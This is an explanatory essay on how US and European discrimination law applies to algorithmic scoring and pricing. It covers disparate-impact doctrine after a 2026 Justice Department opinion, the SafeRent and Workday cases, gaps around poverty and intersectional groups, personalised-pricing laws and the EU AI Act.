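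In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter successfully sued New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam on which white candidates had outperformed minority candidates. The Supreme Court held that an employer may discard results for this reason only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. New Haven did not, because the exam was job-related and the city had no good evidence of an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. The Court did not decide whether liability for effects is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Justice Scalia wrote that the ruling merely postponed "the evil day" when the Court would have to answer that question.

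Employers do face this pressure, but they can often reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race. Duke Power, for example, could have dropped its diploma requirement for everybody. The majority in *Ricci* also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. But New Haven could not cancel the results after candidates had studied for the exam and passed it.

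This distinction matters in the search for less discriminatory models. A lender that compares 100 models before using any of them, and picks an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity, is still designing its test. A lender that withdraws approvals because too many went to white applicants is closer to what New Haven did. The law is much less clear about a lender that replaces a working model for future applicants only, because no one loses a promised loan but the lender is reacting to results by race.

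### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The federal government now takes a much stricter view. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) is a 25-page opinion that the Justice Department's legal advisers wrote for the EEOC on 9 June. Its constitutional argument has three steps:

1. The government may not discriminate by race, except in very narrow circumstances.
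2. It therefore may not press private employers to do so either.
3. Liability for effects alone creates such pressure, so it is unconstitutional unless courts keep it within tight limits.

The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that liability for discriminatory effects is acceptable only as a way to detect hidden intent. It takes this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), where the Supreme Court limited a similar provision of the Voting Rights Act to cases in which the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Court may well read Title VII the same way.

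Under the opinion, a practice passes the business necessity test if it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. The opinion lists requirements that courts should presume to be job-related, including aptitude tests and high school diplomas, both of which Duke Power required. The Office of Legal Counsel reconciles this with *Griggs* by pointing out that the company had segregated its workforce and introduced its tests on the day Title VII took effect, so there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination. But in *Griggs* the Supreme Court accepted that the company had no discriminatory intent and still ruled against it.

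The claimant must also find an alternative that is equally effective, taking its cost into account. If the cost is "reasonably debatable", the employer wins. By that standard, the shop with two areas could justify keeping its two prices even though a single price would lose it only €184. The less discriminatory model that Upstart's monitor favoured would probably fail this test too, because it was expected to cost investors 3.6% of their profit.

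For automated decisions, this nearly abolishes effects liability, because a model that predicts anything a company values is at least "helpful", and a test for hidden intent will usually find nothing. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that civil rights law should require AI screening tools, like any others, to measure what the job requires. She warns that such tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain.

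The Office of Legal Counsel also maintains that a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Taken literally, this position could make it unlawful for a company to choose the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models. It goes well beyond *Ricci* and would penalise companies for the kind of testing that European law encourages.

### What remains of effects liability in the United States

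The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts. It neither amends Title VII nor ends private lawsuits or state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An employee who can find a lawyer and obtain the data can still sue over effects. But losing the EEOC's help is serious, because a federal agency can demand a company's records before any lawsuit begins.

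States have their own laws and officials. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance that existing protections in housing, lending and employment remain enforceable, as Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. Some state laws deal with automated decisions directly:

- Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected characteristics.
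- A 2021 Colorado statute applies to insurers that use outside data or predictive models. It forbids disproportionately negative outcomes for a racial group if they go beyond what the link to insurance losses and costs reasonably explains.
- In Massachusetts, the attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in July 2025. She alleged that its model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at each applicant's college. No court ruled on the allegation.

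Colorado's rule comes closest to the European approach to insurance prices because it allows a disparity only to the extent that risk explains it. State law protects shop customers less. California, for example, applies an effects test to employment, but its main statute on businesses open to the public generally requires intent. State laws may also face a federal challenge. The 2025 executive order directs the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides them, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive order targets disparate impact liability*.

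Deliberately using a proxy to discriminate remains unlawful wherever intentional discrimination is. If a lender picks a postcode in order to avoid Black borrowers, the claimant does not need an effects test. The Trump administration takes the same view when it thinks the proxy favours minorities. In July 2025 Attorney General Bondi warned federally funded organisations against choosing neutral-looking criteria, such as geographic targeting, for their racial effect. She also advised them to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria, but months later her department deleted its own rules about that impact. Pillsbury's *US DOJ rescinds disparate impact rule* describes a tension between that advice and the deletion.

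### SafeRent and Workday

Many companies buy their scoring software from a supplier, which may be the only party that knows how it works. Two American cases test whether claimants can sue the supplier over the software's effects.

SafeRent sells landlords a score that predicts whether an applicant will be a good tenant. In 2022 Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, sued the company in Massachusetts after a landlord turned her down because of her score. She and the other claimants alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and ignored that a voucher pays much of the rent. SafeRent replied that landlords made the decisions. In July 2023 the judge refused to dismiss the Fair Housing Act claim against the company, finding only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation.

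In November 2024, before the case reached trial, the judge approved a settlement of about $2.3 million in which SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. SafeRent also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords its score for certain applicants with vouchers unless an outside organisation validated the score. Because the settlement did not establish that the earlier practice was unlawful, it sets no precedent for other suppliers.

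*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and never got one. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers control their own hiring.

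In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in California, dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his effects claims to continue. Without an effects test, his lawsuit would have ended then. She also accepted that a supplier could be liable as an employer's "agent" if the employer had delegated the screening to it. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over, who can choose to join. Neither order decided whether the tools disadvantage anybody.

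The age claim may also be the least affected by the federal retreat. In a footnote, the Office of Legal Counsel expressly excludes age discrimination from its opinion, because the Constitution restricts distinctions based on age much less strictly than those based on race. An applicant who thinks a hiring tool rejected her for reasons linked to both her age and her ethnicity may therefore find the age claim easier to pursue.

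## Harms that indirect discrimination law does not reach

For goods and services, the EU's non-discrimination directives cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin. If a shop's prices disadvantage Muslims, disabled people or people over 70, those customers have to rely on national law, which varies. An older customer who pays more in a European web shop may therefore have no claim. In the United States, Derek Mobley can pursue an age claim against Workday because employment law there covers age.

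In 2008 the European Commission proposed a directive to extend protection against discrimination based on age, religion, disability and sexual orientation beyond employment. Every national government had to agree, and they still had not done so in early 2025, when the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal.

### Poverty

Neither the EU directives nor Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists poverty as a protected characteristic. The ban on ethnic discrimination can sometimes protect poor people, but only where poverty correlates with ethnic origin. Suppose the visitors from area A pay €12 because they are poor and have no other shop nearby. Since 70% of them are Roma, this may be indirect discrimination. If Roma made up 10% of the visitors in both areas, people in area A would still pay €2 more, but none of them would have a claim.

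Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, give the example of an electricity company that finds that 5% of customers with a certain car, postcode and range of birth years disappear with an average debt of €1,000. The company demands a €1,000 deposit from everyone in this group and €100 from other customers. If the group is poor but has the same ethnic and gender mix as the whole country, nobody can show that the deposit disadvantages a protected group. The company's expected loss is only €50 per customer in the group, but each must pay €1,000 in advance, which is hardest for people without savings.

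If a legislature added poverty to the list of protected characteristics by simply banning discrimination by income, the ban would also protect rich people, who could then challenge progressive taxes, social housing and grants for students from poor families. The legislature could avoid this by protecting only people on low incomes. The *Equality Act 2010* does something similar for disability, since people who aren't disabled can't complain that a company treats disabled people better.

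Lenders and landlords are a harder case because they have good reasons to ask about income. If a ban allowed no defence, a bank would have to offer people loans they couldn't repay. A ban would therefore need a general defence, like the one EU law allows for age discrimination in employment. It could still apply to a shop that charges poor people more because they have few alternatives.

### Groups without a name

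Some Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance if the customer's house number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C, presumably because they had found a correlation with accidents. Nobody thinks of people with such house numbers as a social group, and no discrimination statute mentions them.

The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues that algorithms constantly create groups that discrimination law doesn't protect. Some have ordinary names, such as dog owners, but others consist of people who share a pattern of clicks that no one could describe. She thinks the law should protect these groups too, because people can't avoid a criterion they don't know about or understand, which she considers effectively immutable for that reason.

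But immutability isn't a reliable guide. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the law protects religion, which people can change, while universities may select students by talent, which people can't choose. People also haven't historically faced contempt or exclusion because of their house number, so several theories of why discrimination is wrong wouldn't apply to the insurers' use of it.

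The case for protection is stronger if the same people lose repeatedly than if they pay a single surcharge because of their house number, which seems more like an irritation than an injustice. If an insurer, a bank and an electricity company all buy the same score, people with a low score will pay more for all three services, even if they have nothing else in common.

### Right on average, wrong for one person

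A price can also be unfair to an individual even if no group is at a disadvantage. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 drivers in a postcode will cost an insurer £500 each, and the other 100 will cost £300 each. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone the average cost of £480. The 100 cheaper drivers then pay £180 too much, and the 900 others pay £20 too little.

The insurer's prediction for the postcode is correct. If the 100 drivers have the same ethnic mix as their neighbours, there is no indirect discrimination, but there may be if a minority suffers such errors more often. It is also not clear that the insurer has done anything wrong, because every insurance price is an average over people who differ.

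The insurer could distinguish these drivers better if it tracked how they drive, but then it would know far more about all 1,000 of them. A right to have a person reconsider the price would be less intrusive, but the GDPR grants that right only for some automated decisions. The right would also help only customers who can prove that they differ from their neighbours.

### Combinations of characteristics

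An audit that checks one characteristic at a time can miss people who are at a disadvantage because of two. Suppose a shop has these customers:

| | Customers | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Roma women | 50 | €12 |
| Roma men | 50 | €8 |
| Other women | 450 | €10 |
| Other men | 450 | €10 |

Roma and non-Roma both pay €10 on average, so an audit by ethnicity finds no difference. Women pay €10.20 and men €9.80, a 4% gap that the auditor might dismiss as small, but Roma women pay 20% more than other women.

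The auditor could check every combination, but would soon have too little data on each. Six characteristics with only two values each produce 64 combinations, so 1,000 customers would leave fewer than 16 per combination on average. Testing all 64 at the usual 5% level would also produce about three false alarms.

Even if someone discovers the pattern, EU law may offer no remedy. David Parris, a gay lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, could leave his partner a survivor's pension only if they had married or entered a civil partnership before he turned 60. He turned 60 in 2006, but Ireland did not recognise same-sex partnerships until 2011. The rule therefore excluded older gay employees in particular. In *Parris* (2016), the CJEU found no unlawful discrimination based on sexual orientation or age, and held that combining the two did not create a new category of discrimination. By the same reasoning,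 the Roma women would probably lose too.

### Closed, open and mixed lists

All of these gaps depend partly on how a statute lists the protected characteristics. The EU directives use closed lists, which judges can't extend. Article 20 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is fully open, because it guarantees that everyone is equal before the law and names no characteristics. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights is in between, with an open-ended list of examples that Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call semi-closed.

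With a closed list, companies can tell in advance which distinctions are risky, and an elected legislature decides who needs protection. But the list is slow to change, as the history of the 2008 proposal shows. Closed lists of exceptions can be too rigid as well. Dutch equality law had no exception for public health when the blood service turned away sexually active gay men because of the risk of HIV. The rule looked like direct discrimination, but the Dutch equality body therefore classified it as indirect, which let it accept a justification.

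An open list of protected characteristics covers everybody, including people treated differently because they have a letter in their house number. However, somebody could then go to court over a slightly higher tax on one type of car. Companies would find it hard to predict which distinctions they could defend, and judges rather than legislators would decide which groups deserve protection.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius prefer a semi-closed list with a general defence of justification. A company would need better reasons for using a criterion the more it resembled the listed examples. They want national legislatures to adopt such a clause, which people could invoke against companies. The existing European clauses offer limited help because Article 14 applies only together with another Convention right, and the Charter's semi-closed list applies only where EU law is involved.

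Such a clause would make cases much easier to prove. A customer in area A would only have to show that the shop charges €12 there and €10 elsewhere, and wouldn't need data on ethnicity. The shop would then have to give its reasons. But every shop with a student discount would also have to justify it, and the courts would need a quick way to dismiss weak claims.

The clause would probably help poor people more than unnamed groups, such as people with a certain house number. "Property" and "social origin" are among the examples in Article 14, so a court could treat poverty as similar. A house number resembles none of the examples, and an insurer that used it to set prices might only have to show that it predicts accidents.

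### Telling customers that a price is personalised

Lawmakers can regulate the pricing method without deciding which groups deserve protection. Since May 2022, EU consumer law has required online sellers to tell customers when a price was personalised using automated decision-making. Sellers don't have to reveal which data they used or what other people pay. The preamble to the rule describes profiling customers' behaviour to assess their purchasing power, so the rule probably wouldn't cover a regional price list like the Princeton Review's.

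It is unclear how many European shops personalise prices. Grochowski, Jabłonowska and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination and Consumer Protection*, cite a 2018 study of 160 shopping websites that found no consistent, systematic personalised pricing in the EU markets it covered. A German study from 2021 had a similar result. Shops may avoid personalised pricing because they fear angering customers. If so, a compulsory notice might discourage the practice even though it contains little information. But Grochowski and colleagues also point out that personalised prices are hard to detect, partly because many online prices change often anyway.

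New York has had a stricter disclosure law since 10 November 2025. According to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), companies must display the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" or risk a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws* (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit against the law because the state may require such notices to prevent deception if they aren't too burdensome.

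Even if this law applies to prices based on ZIP codes, it would have changed little for the families in Flushing who saw the Princeton Review's top price. The website already asked for their ZIP code before it showed a price. The notice the law requires would not have told them that people in Dallas paid $1,800 less, or that Asians were more likely to see the higher prices.

### Bans on pricing by personal data

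In June 2026 New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would replace the notice with a ban. Companies could no longer set individual prices using data traceable to a person or device, such as browsing history, income or real-time location (Godoy, *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*, 2026). They could still offer loyalty discounts and discounts for groups such as pensioners and teachers. Penalties would be up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one (Loeb & Loeb, *One Fair Price Act*, 2026).

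The bill is not yet law. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto it, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026). On 1 December a business association was still urging her to veto it, arguing that it would also restrict personalised discounts (Bolt, 2026, *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto*).

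Three other states have enacted bans this year, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) compares:

- Maryland's applies to large food shops and food delivery services. They may not use personal data to charge a customer more for food that is exempt from sales tax.
- Connecticut's covers retailers of physical and digital goods. Other businesses that raise online prices using personal data must display a notice.
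- New Jersey's covers groceries, including items such as cleaning products and pet food. Customers can sue for three times their loss, although it is unclear how a court would calculate that loss.

California nearly joined them. Its Senate passed a bill by 22 votes to 14 on 31 August, but the Assembly did not hold the final vote, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies*.

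The table shows what each rule would mean for an online tutoring company that sets its prices by ZIP code or postcode, as the Princeton Review did.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Likely effect on the tutoring company |
|---|---|---|
| EU disclosure duty | In force since May 2022 | None, unless it profiles customers |
| New York disclosure law | In force since November 2025 | A notice at most |
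| New York ban | Awaiting the governor's decision | A ban, if ZIP codes count as personal data |
| Maryland ban | In force since October 2026 | None |
| Connecticut ban | Starts in February 2027 | No ban, but possibly a notice |
| New Jersey ban | Starts in August 2027 | None |

Only New York's bill might stop the practice. Regulatory Oversight's *New York Passes One Fair Price Act Banning Surveillance Pricing* (2026) includes ZIP codes among the personal data that companies use for this kind of pricing. But thousands of people share a ZIP code, so a company could argue that the code doesn't identify anyone. If the company lost that argument, it might charge everyone in the state $8,400, because a ban on individual prices doesn't cap a uniform price.

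Exceptions weaken the bans further. Maryland allows price differences that reflect supply and demand in different places, which is how the shop with two areas set its prices. Connecticut lets retailers use personal data to offer discounts that attract new customers, if they display the terms prominently. A shop could therefore raise its normal price and give discounts to the customers who would otherwise leave.

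These laws also have a different purpose from discrimination law. A ban on using personal data to set prices would stop a shop from charging more to people who use a certain browser, whether or not they belong to a protected group. But a chain that sets one price per store needs no personal data and may still charge an ethnic minority more on average.

Maryland's law comes closest to combining the two approaches. It also bars the food shops and delivery services it covers from using data that reveal a protected characteristic, even by implication, if this denies the customer an advantage that others get. This ban might cover proxies for ethnicity. However, only the attorney general's office can enforce the law, and it must first give the company 45 days to correct the violation.

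A ban can also harm some of the people it is meant to protect. If the shop had to charge the same price everywhere and chose the most profitable one, Roma in area B would pay slightly more than they do now. Grochowski and colleagues find that economic research is divided on whether price differentiation leaves consumers better or worse off overall.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act doesn't ban price differentiation, but it imposes extra requirements on the AI systems on its high-risk list. The list includes credit scoring, except to detect fraud, so it probably covers a bank that uses a credit score to set interest rates. It also includes life and health insurance but not car insurance, where researchers found price gaps of hundreds of pounds or dollars a year. Shops, taxi apps and airlines aren't on the list either. Education is on it only for purposes such as admissions, assessment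 and supervising exams, so the list would not cover the pricing of a tutoring course.

The duties for systems on the list start in December 2027 and include managing risks, checking data quality, keeping records and arranging human oversight. These duties might reveal a disparity, but a high-risk system may still charge one group more than another if discrimination law allows it.

Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited companies from using AI to exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", which refers at least indirectly to poverty. The prohibition applies only if the system also materially distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A high price alone would rarely meet that condition.

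Zuiderveen Borgesius argues for separate rules for each sector rather than one set for all algorithms. In pricing, for example, an insurer that ignores risk may lose its low-risk customers, while a shop can often charge everyone the same at little cost. A ban on using personal data to set prices that suits a supermarket could therefore make car insurance unworkable. A duty to test prices for ethnic disparities would be more useful for car insurance.
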